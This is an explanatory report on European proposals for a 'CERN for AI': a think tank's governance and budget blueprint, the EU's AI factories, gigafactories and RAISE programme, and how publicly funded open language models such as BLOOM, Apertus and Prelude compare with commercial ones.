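Under the proposal, strategic decisions, such as changing the admission rules, would need one supermajority among all full members and another among the founders. This would stop newcomers from changing the laboratory's purpose. But if Canada were a founder and Japan joined later, Japan could pay as much as Canada and never have the same power.

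### The budget

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, within a range of €30–35 billion:

| Item | Main assumption | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt | 6.5 |
| Connections between chips | Adds 28% within racks and 15% between racks | 5 |
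| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | 1 |
| **Total** | | **31.5** |

The first three items come to €24.5 billion, so more than three quarters of the money would go on data centres. Two of the figures do not quite follow from the assumptions. At the stated price and level of use, energy would cost about €0.9 billion and the connections about €5.6 billion. These two differences cancel out, so the total does not change.

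The laboratory would spend €10.5 billion a year, about seven times as much as CERN. CLAIRE and euRobotics had asked for about €16.7 billion a year. The laboratory's 200,000 superchips would contain two accelerators each, for a total of 400,000, or four times LAION's minimum. It would house them at one to five sites with plenty of space and clean electricity, while most of the researchers would work together at a separate site in an attractive city. Spreading the chips across every member country would please more governments but slow the training of large models.

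The report proposed 200,000 superchips, a number meant to make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026. It also said that Google alone had ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips, on top of millions of chips of its own design, and that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a site with millions more. On those figures, the laboratory would have been well behind the largest companies. It would have been far ahead of the EU's public supercomputers, since the funding programme at the time could have bought at most about 5,000 superchips for each of them.

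Most of the initial money would come from the EU, national governments and selected companies. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to find such a sum in the existing EU budget. They suggested that member states could borrow it jointly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they borrowed more than €700 billion, or pool money from the Commission, governments and companies. According to the later blueprint, there was some room in the current EU budget and there would be more in the next one. Countries that hosted a data centre might pay for it themselves.

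The blueprint adds three less predictable sources of income. Companies could pay for programmes that interest them in return for part of the intellectual property, buy licences to models that the laboratory has not released openly, or rent spare compute. Members might receive dividends. Reddel and Pataki suggest that governments could use the revenue to fund more research or lower taxes.

It would be unwise to count on that revenue. The laboratory is supposed to choose research that companies would not do by themselves, and companies often avoid a project because it isn't profitable. Juijn and colleagues argue that if the research failed, the laboratory could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting out the chips. That depends on strong demand for older chips, and the blueprint puts their average life at only four years.

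### Joint Undertaking or treaty?

The Centre for Future Generations would prefer to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between public and private members under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing bodies, including CERN and Imec, a Belgian chip research centre. The laboratory would have to offer competitive salaries, accept private money, sell products, include countries outside the EU and, above all, start soon. The centre concluded that a Joint Undertaking could do all of this and that a treaty like CERN's would take too long.

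The network CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, wants a treaty instead, to secure lasting funding and independence. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens name the Commission among the bodies that should not control the laboratory.

The argument that a laboratory could be set up quickly relies on the example of EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, which started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN took much longer. Seifert, who wrote a history of CERN's founding in response to the Centre's reports, counts almost four and a half years from a speech in December 1949 to full ratification, but the Convention came into force in September 1954, so it took closer to five.

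This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two counts start at different stages. In Seifert's account, it took 26 months to get eleven countries to sign a first agreement. Supporters of a Joint Undertaking would also have to win governments over, but EuroHPC's ten months leave that stage out. After the first agreement, CERN's founders needed about 16 months to finish the Convention and another 15 for enough countries to ratify it. So from that point a treaty might take 31 months, compared with EuroHPC's ten. That is still a long time in AI, though CERN's founders settled on Geneva as the site while they were still writing the Convention.

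CERN also had help that a European AI laboratory might not get. According to Seifert, the American physicist Isidor Rabi put the idea to UNESCO in 1950 with the backing of the US government, which wanted to tie West Germany into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert admits the account is partly guesswork. The US government would have less reason to help with a laboratory meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

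EuroHPC's early start is also weak evidence of how soon a laboratory could do research. At the end of 2023, five years after the EU created it, EuroHPC had 36 staff, while the new laboratory would need 3,000. The European Court of Auditors reported that EuroHPC had hired only 21 people that year and was having serious trouble meeting its target.

The Centre for Future Generations blames EuroHPC's hiring difficulties on unclear governance and on restrictions that EuroHPC chose to adopt, including rules on nationality. It wants the new laboratory to avoid both. But EuroHPC gave the auditors different reasons, which the blueprint quotes in a footnote. It said it had too few administrators to handle recruitment and that the specialists it needed were rare. A budget of €500,000 a year for each employee would attract more of these specialists, but a clearer division of duties between the board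 and the director would not.

CAIRNE's strongest argument is independence. A Joint Undertaking exists under an EU regulation, and EU ministers decide what that regulation allows. EuroHPC, for example, needed new legal powers before it could support AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the Commission is planning. Ministers approved the change on 9 December 2025, according to CZELO's *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December*. Britain belongs to EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes, but has no vote among the ministers. Similarly, Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be full members of the new laboratory's board and still have no vote on the law that created it, which fits poorly with the proposed equal partnership.

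The argument that a treaty would secure lasting funds is weaker. A treaty would free the laboratory from the EU's seven-year budget negotiations, but members could still leave, as CERN's members can within two years of giving notice. The blueprint overstates how secure CERN's funding is when it says that countries commit to at least seven years.

A Joint Undertaking makes sense for a mainly European laboratory that needs to open quickly and work with companies. A treaty would be better if Britain and Canada are to be equal partners. Governments might also start with a temporary agreement and negotiate the treaty while the first teams are at work, much as CERN's founders did.

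### How much of CERN is left?

The laboratory would pool compute that outside researchers could use. But they would have less freedom than CERN's users, because most would join a programme that somebody else had designed and depend on its director for funding and compute.

The laboratory would be only partly committed to publication. Openness would be normal in the lower tier, and hiding information without a good security reason could end a programme. But the laboratory would close some models as they became more dangerous, and sell licences to them. It would therefore have both a financial and a safety reason to keep a model closed, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had decided the matter. CERN's Convention avoids this problem by requiring publication.

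The proposal gives the laboratory no exclusive right to develop AI. It assumes that American companies will continue developing AI, and it favours having several centres of innovation in the world. Its rule against doing what others already do is a broader version of CERN's duty to avoid duplicating its members' research.

The laboratory would not regulate anyone. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit that would assess dangerous AI capabilities and pass warnings to governments, but they insist on keeping it separate from the regulators because companies might otherwise be afraid to report their own accidents.

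The design matches CERN on the two questions about legal power, but in most other respects it resembles a European ARPA with a very large computer. The laboratory would close each programme after a few years, whereas CERN lets groups of scientists work on an experiment for decades. The laboratory would also have to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start.

### Criticism and later versions

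Published criticism of the two reports has been thin. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, objected to the authors' lack of academic credentials. Seifert replied that Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work of founding CERN, succeeded through persistence, integrity and knowing the right people. Amaldi is a slightly odd example, since he was also a distinguished physicist, but credentials don't affect whether the budget or the voting rules make sense.

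The plan was revised in 2025, when the Commission was preparing the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) to pool AI resources for scientists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence* proposed turning RAISE into the research half of the laboratory, with a central team, a network of programmes and independence from the Commission, "perhaps" as a Joint Undertaking. It could begin in smaller centres or on rented machines, and would use the public share of the gigafactories' compute. This would remove most of the €25 billion for data centres from the laboratory's budget, but the laboratory would lose control of its most important equipment.

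By October, the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* had noted that member states and companies would allocate at least 83 per cent of the gigafactories' compute, leaving the EU with 17 per cent at most. Reddel, who leads the think tank's work on advanced AI, said that the Commission's strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". He wanted the EU to choose between giving academics compute, building an agency like ARPA and creating a frontier laboratory with its own staff. The January blueprint had presented combining the agency and the laboratory as a strength.

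The same statement argued that a network could not do the job of a frontier laboratory, because training the largest models takes concentrated effort by people in one organisation. But it conceded that such a laboratory would need much more money, and would need it much sooner than the next EU budget could provide it, and that the project might be difficult under the EU's current constraints. In January its authors had thought the current budget still offered opportunities.

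The Centre for Future Generations' later report, *AI Preparedness*, still recommends a CERN for AI, now as one of twenty measures. It is not among the six most urgent, which include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and relaxing planning rules for data centres. The report lists the laboratory under "long-term positioning", after both data centres and a separate recommendation for agencies modelled on ARPA.

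Two of the blueprint's five authors, Juijn and Petropoulos, have since moved to another think tank, the Arq Foundation. In June 2026 they and several co-authors published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe fails to prepare for advanced AI. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the main character works at the European Commission and cannot get her bosses to take AI seriously enough.

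## What has the European Union built under the name?

The EU has not built a laboratory called a CERN for AI. As of early December 2026, it has public supercomputers for AI, an open call for companies to build as many as seven much larger data centres, and a network for scientists called RAISE. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has at different times described both the data centres and RAISE as its version of a CERN for AI.

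### How the phrase changed its meaning

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, first promised a European AI Research Council in July 2024, when she was seeking a second term. The council was to pool resources as CERN does.

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, von der Leyen applied the comparison to a different project when she launched InvestAI, which aimed to bring €200 billion of investment into European AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would find the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for four "AI gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 of the newest AI chips and specialise in training very large models. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), she called this public–private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". In her *Speech by President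 von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said she wanted to "replicate the success story" of CERN and welcomed "talents of the world".

Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported mixed reactions. The industry association DigitalEurope complained that none of the public money was "fresh", since the first funds would come from existing programmes. Bálint Pataki, who had just co-written the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, was much more positive and thought the gigafactories were the right vehicle for a CERN for AI because research on trustworthy AI needs so much compute. The EU had not yet decided who would control the machines.

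The same announcement separately promised a research council, which was soon renamed. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations responded to a consultation on "paving the way for a European AI research council", but when the Commission published the strategy that October, the subtitle referred to RAISE instead. Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending* reported that RAISE, too, was supposed to fulfil the commitment to a CERN for AI. By then the Commission had put the computers in one programme and the scientists in another.

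### The machines that exist

The EU has made the most progress on its AI factories, which are public supercomputers, either new or upgraded for AI, with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking responsible for them, is setting up 19 factories and 13 affiliated "antennas" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EuroHPC already has 12 supercomputers around Europe, and researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them.

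Von der Leyen said in Paris that €10 billion was going into the AI factories. EuroHPC JU's slides for gigafactory bidders put the investment at €2.6 billion. The two figures may cover different things, but the gap is a reason for caution about such headline sums.

The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which went on sale in 2022. EU officials consider the AI factories suitable mainly for medium-sized models. The Commission estimates that the EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with 75 per cent in the United States.

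### Seven gigafactories

The gigafactories are supposed to close some of that gap. On 30 July 2026, with its new legal powers in place, EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven sites in at least seven countries. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two sizes:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
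| Minimum size after expansion (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a site could meet these minimums with fewer physical chips. Bidders may build as far beyond the minimums as they like, but the EU will not pay more.

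Only the first phase has firm EU funding, totaling €1 billion. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. Medium sites would need the later expansion to become gigafactories, which by law have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. With 25,000 H100 equivalents, a medium site would open at about the size of JUPITER.

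The timetable has slipped as well. EuroHPC originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bids for large sites were due on 3 December and those for medium sites are due on 4 February 2027. EuroHPC allowed the extra time for medium sites so that governments could get their contributions through their national budgets. Eighteen member states had signed up to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Winners have up to 18 months to open their sites after signing a contract. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the Commission's target, which now looks optimistic for the medium sites.

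### Who pays for a gigafactory, and who runs it?

EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. A consortium, which may include companies, investors and public bodies, has to raise the money, build the site and cover its running costs. The EU and national governments are customers. Once the site opens, they pay in instalments over five years for a guaranteed amount of computing time.

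The EU's purchases at each site can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of that site's computing equipment, and national governments must spend at least as much as the EU. At a large site with €4 billion of equipment, the EU could spend at most €680 million, and governments would have to at least match its spending. The EU could spend the full €1 billion in the table only if the consortium had about €5.9 billion of equipment.

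*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) also offered a model in which EuroHPC would have paid for part of the equipment and owned that part for at least five years. EuroHPC decided to buy computing time instead, which is quicker to arrange and leaves the construction risk with the consortium. But the EU will own none of the machines, so it will have no equipment to keep if a consortium loses interest in public research after the contract ends.

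The consortium that runs the site must have a lead member under European control, and the organisation that operates the machines must have its legal seat in the EU. Other members can come from outside the EU, including from any OECD country. Most of the chips will probably be American. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can get hardware.

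A public governance body of representatives from the Commission and the paying governments oversees each site. The consortium needs the body's approval to change the site's ownership or strategic purpose, or to sell computing time to foreign customers who might threaten European interests. The consortium manages everything else itself. Unlike CERN's Council, the body has no say over research, because a gigafactory has no research programme of its own.

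The consortium also has to find customers for the rest of its capacity. These can include hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which may run their part of a gigafactory outside the EU's general sovereignty rules. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that Europe wants gigafactories to depend less on these companies, yet they may be the only customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable.

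To limit the damage, EuroHPC still requires foreign customers to go through security screening and bidders to have a plan for finding more European customers over time. That would help if European demand grows as fast as the Commission hopes. If it doesn't, the consortium will have good reason to keep its American customers.

### What would researchers get?

The EU gets computing time at a gigafactory in proportion to what it spends, and the law does not reserve a fixed share for public research. The bidder's hourly price determines how much time the money buys. That price normally has to cover electricity, buildings and staff as well as chips. Suppose these other costs come to €2 billion over five years at the large site in the example. If the consortium charged just enough to recover its total costs of €6 billion, the EU's €680 million would buy about 11 per cent of the time, and national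 governments would get another 11 per cent.

EuroHPC will compare bidders' prices when it chooses the winners, and it expects large discounts in return for a long-term commitment. Prices for the same computing performance also can't rise in the second phase.

Public bodies, which should include most European universities, can use the EU's share free of charge. So can small companies working on their own innovations, and larger companies if the EU is funding the research. EuroHPC's governing board has to set aside some computing time for EU-funded research projects and correct serious imbalances between types of users, but the regulation contains no percentages.

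Much of the initial computing time will go to people who use AI models rather than develop them. For the first contracts, EuroHPC plans to buy half of its time at medium sites, and 40 per cent at large ones, as ready-made AI services. These are mainly for public administrations and small companies, and can include access to commercial models. A city council could use one to translate documents, for example, which may be very useful but is not AI research.

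The rest would still be a lot of compute. If the EU's 11 per cent at a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents all went to one project, that project could have the entire site for about 41 days a year. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier training example, this would provide about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, four times as much as that example used. But the consortium's paying customers may be using the machines, and it only has to make its best efforts to clear them for such a run. Both sides also have to agree on how to do it.

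Users have no general duty to publish under Article 12b of the regulation, which governs gigafactories. Researchers with grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must make their papers openly available, but that is a condition of the grant and applies wherever they do the computing. A start-up could train a model for free on the EU's share and keep the weights secret.

The one exception is that EuroHPC can hold a competition for projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and give the winners free computing time. The winners must then make their models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. This requirement is still weaker than LAION's proposal, because a licence that only Europeans could use might satisfy it.

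### RAISE

RAISE is for scientists, whereas most of a gigafactory's users may be businesses. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) calls it a "virtual institute" for research on AI itself and for the use of AI in other sciences. Its members would work in networks of existing laboratories, most of them devoted to a particular scientific field. A separate network would link Europe's frontier AI laboratories.

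In materials science, for example, a network might bring together laboratories looking for better batteries. They would agree on a common format for their data, share results and train a model on them. They would use the model to identify new materials, and automated laboratories would make and test some of these. RAISE would help the network get compute and funding, but the network's researchers would stay in their existing jobs.

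The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025), the pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, €1 million less than the strategy had announced a month earlier. Of this, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training. A separate €3 million project coordinates the scientists. The pilot's calls cover two years, and its total funding is less than a tenth of what CERN receives in a single year.

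The Commission also wants to spend €600 million from Horizon Europe on gigafactory time for researchers and start-ups, which they can use only once a gigafactory opens. This money is probably part of the €1 billion in the first phase. If so, research would be a larger part of the gigafactories than the rest of the plan suggests.

RAISE's funding after 2027 is less clearly defined. The Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year, and to keep it at a similar level in the next research programme, which starts in 2028. That figure covers all of the programme's AI research, and the Commission did not specify RAISE's share in its launch announcement. It also expects national governments and companies to contribute.

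RAISE gained a hub on 15 October 2026. It is a gateway where researchers can look for data, computing power and collaborators, according to *RAISE Hub* (2026) by EGI, a federation of computing centres for science. CLAIRE had a different kind of hub in mind.

On the same day, at a summit in Dublin, the Commission announced the first pledges to RAISE from outside the public sector. They came from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the drug company Sanofi, the scientific publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can contribute access to AI models, compute, software licences, data or training. They must show that their support is long-term and goes beyond their direct commercial interests.

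The Commission would probably find the last condition hard to enforce. Nvidia sells chips to laboratories, Elsevier sells them journals, and a scientist who builds a project around a donated tool may well pay for it later. The gifts may also be small. That week, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud offered up to 200 European researchers access to frontier models and $3 million of compute, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). This offer may be separate from Google DeepMind's pledge to RAISE, but it gives some idea of scale. Split among 200 researchers, the compute would average $15,000 each, which is plenty for many experiments with existing models but far too little to train a large one.

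### Is either one a laboratory?

Like CERN, both programmes differ from an exclusive developer because they leave others free to do the same work. A company that loses the gigafactory tender can still build its own data centre, and scientists outside RAISE can train whatever models they like. Neither programme regulates other developers. The EU does that through a separate law, the AI Act, and the public body that supervises a gigafactory has no authority over anyone else's facilities.

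They do less well on the other two tests. The gigafactories partly pool compute, because governments buy time together and let outside researchers use it, but companies own the machines and may use most of the capacity. RAISE has no machines of its own and helps scientists get access to other people's. The Commission wants discoveries made with RAISE's help to be available to all scientists, but this aim is much weaker than CERN's treaty obligation to publish.

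A gigafactory rents out computers and its operator has no duty to do research, so it is not a laboratory in any ordinary sense. RAISE has plenty of researchers, but they work for other institutions. CERN's users do too, but they come together because CERN runs machines that their own institutions don't have. RAISE has a secretariat and is supposed to have an academic advisory board. The Commission also plans to include scientists, governments and companies in RAISE's management, but at the launch it had not yet worked out the permanent arrangements.

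The EU's AI factories probably resemble the LHC's computing grid more than any other part of CERN. But that grid exists because a collider in Geneva produces data for everyone to analyse, while the EU has started with the computing and has no central laboratory. Some of the factories have still been useful, helping researchers to train open models.

### The argument over the name

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" and dismiss its AI programme for science as largely "a bundle of Horizon Europe calls". They are mostly right, judging by the six features of CERN that their organisation, CAIRNE, identifies. Neither programme has its own treaty or a single central site, and both rely on the Commission and the EU budget.

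Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a Commission spokeswoman described the comparison with CERN as symbolic. That is a reasonable defence of "akin to", but it fits less well with von der Leyen's promise to replicate CERN's success, which she made in a speech about how to spend billions of euros.

The Commission has a better case for RAISE's design than for the name. It argues that Europe has excellent research groups in many fields, but they are short of compute and data and work too separately. Connecting them would let them take on larger problems, and building RAISE in stages would let it change as AI does. One Commission official told Science|Business that the United States and China spend a lot on AI in science but have no comparable strategy.

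This argument is fairly convincing for AI in science. A laboratory that studies proteins needs its own instruments and biologists nearby, and moving its AI specialists to a central site could make their work harder. The official's point about strategy is less convincing, since American and Chinese money may matter more than the lack of a plan.

For general-purpose AI, the argument is much weaker. The Centre for Future Generations, which wanted RAISE to have a central team, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by putting strong researchers together with huge amounts of compute. Someone has to decide which large model to train and give one team most of the chips for months, and it is not clear who in RAISE could do that.

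Europe's existing intergovernmental laboratories, including CERN and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), have taken a position closer to the Commission's, since the research council they offered to help would not need its own laboratory. They have an interest in this because a new central laboratory would compete with them for money and staff, but they also have experience that RAISE could use. The Commission credits EMBL with supplying high-quality data for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and now has two million users among researchers. Google DeepMind, which had far more compute than EMBL, built the program. Campaigners for a CERN for AI want Europe to be able to both supply such data and build such models.

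### Switzerland

Although CERN has its headquarters in Switzerland, the Commission's spokeswoman told Swissinfo in 2025 that the gigafactory programme was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN did not imply a role for Switzerland.

Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared Switzerland might lose access if its relations with the EU worsened, or if the EU came to treat AI as a strategic technology and excluded non-members, as it already did in parts of cybersecurity. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful. He had heard in Brussels that Switzerland was still a candidate, because nobody had decided where the sites would be.

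The 2026 regulation has since settled part of the question. A gigafactory must be in an EU member state, so Switzerland can't host one. But researchers in countries associated with Horizon Europe can use the EU's share of the computing time, and Swiss universities rejoined the programme in 2025. Rizzoli's second fear could still come true. EuroHPC's governing board can write separate access rules for projects it considers strategic or related to security, and an increasing amount of AI research could fall into either category.

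## What have publicly funded open models achieved?

Several governments have let researchers train open language models on public supercomputers, though none has paid for a laboratory on the scale that campaigners want. These models are the closest thing to experimental evidence for a CERN for AI.

Developers measure a language model's size in *parameters*, the numbers that make up its weights, and its training text in *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of one. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. The compute figures for BLOOM and Prelude in this table are based on that rule, while the Swiss team published its own estimate for Apertus.

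| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus 70B (2025) | Prelude 9B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | French computing grant | Swiss public research institutions | EU grant and computing time |
| Machine | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland | Leonardo, Italy |
| Accelerators | 384 | Up to 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 9 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 366 billion | 15 trillion | About 10 trillion |
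| Human languages | 46 | 1,811 | About 35 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

### BLOOM

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration that formed around a single grant of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started it, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *BLOOM* that when the project began, only one other non-corporate group outside China was developing large language models.

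BLOOM's final training run took three and a half months. One or two accelerators failed in a typical week, but spare machines took over, so the team lost little time. The team compared BLOOM with OPT-175B, a Meta model of almost the same size, on English tasks. OPT generally did better when the prompt included no worked example, and BLOOM matched or beat it when the prompt included one. On most of the tasks, average scores were close to what guessing would produce.

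BLOOM was trained on far too little text for its size, about two tokens per parameter. During its training, other researchers published evidence that large models needed much more. BigScience had already used nearly all its text, so it trained the model on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text. Apertus, a later model, was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

BigScience released BLOOM's weights under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use. It also released the code and a detailed log of what went wrong during training, and made BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions better. But BLOOM was expensive to use, and the team's own online service ran it on 16 accelerators.

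### Apertus

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of the Alps supercomputer triggered the decision to build the Swiss model Apertus, although the researchers also wanted public control over AI and more respect for the owners of training data. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and the telecoms company Swisscom is a partner, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*.

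The team released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), it published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and scripts for recreating the training data. About 40 per cent of the training text was in languages other than English. The main training run for the larger model used around 6 million accelerator-hours.

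Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and can optionally work through a problem before answering. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team trained the existing larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion.

CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and that Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one organisation's computers may download the same model many times.

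ZueriCityGPT, a Zurich city information service, shows the competition Apertus faces. The web developer Liip has tested Apertus 1.5 on the service, but the public version runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest member of an OpenAI model family from July 2026, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*.

Other Swiss organisations are helping to improve Apertus. Proton, which runs an encrypted email service, will give the researchers feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Apertus has also become much better at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, which few commercial developers would have much reason to spend time on. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, credits its own translation system with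 part of the improvement.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released its first model, Prelude, on 3 December 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Prelude 9B*). It is too new to have been used much. Prelude is a base model, which means it continues a piece of text but can't hold a conversation. The consortium expects to release a version that can within weeks. A model with 32 billion parameters is next.

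According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release includes the weights, intermediate versions, code, training logs and test results, all under a standard open-source licence. It also includes the training data, except the data for the final phase, which the consortium is still preparing. About 80 per cent of the data is English text, mathematics and code, a large share for a model meant to serve Europe's languages.

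Prelude came out more than a year after Apertus 70B and used about a twelfth as much compute. The project has also produced research that other teams can use. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), which used Finland's LUMI supercomputer, examines how to set the learning rate as models grow. This rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training. The Apertus team did not have time to work out how to set it and suspects that the rate it chose was too low.

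### LAION and Jülich

LAION, the association behind the 2023 petition, has worked for years with the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Together they mostly measure how models and datasets improve with scale.

Their best-known study, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), concerns models like OpenAI's CLIP, which match pictures with captions. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not its training data, so LAION's volunteers collected pictures and captions from the web. The researchers then trained a series of models on up to two billion pairs. They used Jülich's JUWELS Booster, with computing time from Germany's Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, and additional machines from the company Stability AI. Performance rose predictably with scale, but the open models improved at different rates from OpenAI's models with the same architecture. The researchers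 attributed this difference to the training data.

The collaboration later compared newer models in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) and released a set of reference language models in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025). Both projects used JUWELS Booster and Leonardo. Researchers can use the reference models to check whether a new dataset is better than older ones, though the models would make poor assistants.

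### How far behind are the public models?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus against other open models in September 2025. These are some of the percentage scores for the versions that follow instructions:

| Model | Developer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Common sense in several languages (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
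| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, US non-profit | 77.9 | 44.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | 87.5 | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba, China | 86.6 | 67.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba, China | 83.7 | 69.2 | 48.0 |

Apertus led on the multilingual test but was far behind in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 66.8 per cent in mathematics, more than twice as much as Apertus 70B, a model nearly nine times its size. The Apertus team also wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland, on which the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B scored 72.7 per cent and the base version of Apertus 70B scored 60.2 per cent.

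The public models compare best with other fully open ones. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on another European model, gives HellaSwag scores for 17 languages other than English. The small Apertus model beat the much larger EuroLLM in 13 of them, and both did far better than OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute, an American non-profit. In Danish, for example, Apertus scored 68.2 per cent, EuroLLM 68.5 and OLMo 39.4. Public money has therefore given speakers of smaller languages fully open models that work better in their languages than the Allen Institute's does.

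The newest public models are harder to compare precisely with their rivals. Swiss AI released Apertus 1.5 without test scores and promised them in a later technical report. OpenEuroLLM compares Prelude with similar models and says it is among the strongest of them on multilingual tests. Neither release included a comparison with the best Chinese or closed models of late 2026, but those are undoubtedly much more capable. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

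### What caused the gap?

Differences in compute don't account for much of the gap in the 2025 scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the base for the later Llama model in the table, has the same number of parameters as Apertus, and both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the main training runs must have needed similar amounts of compute. The base models were almost level on general language tasks, at 67.3 per cent for Llama and 67.5 for Apertus, but Llama led on factual knowledge by 66.7 per cent to 58.9.

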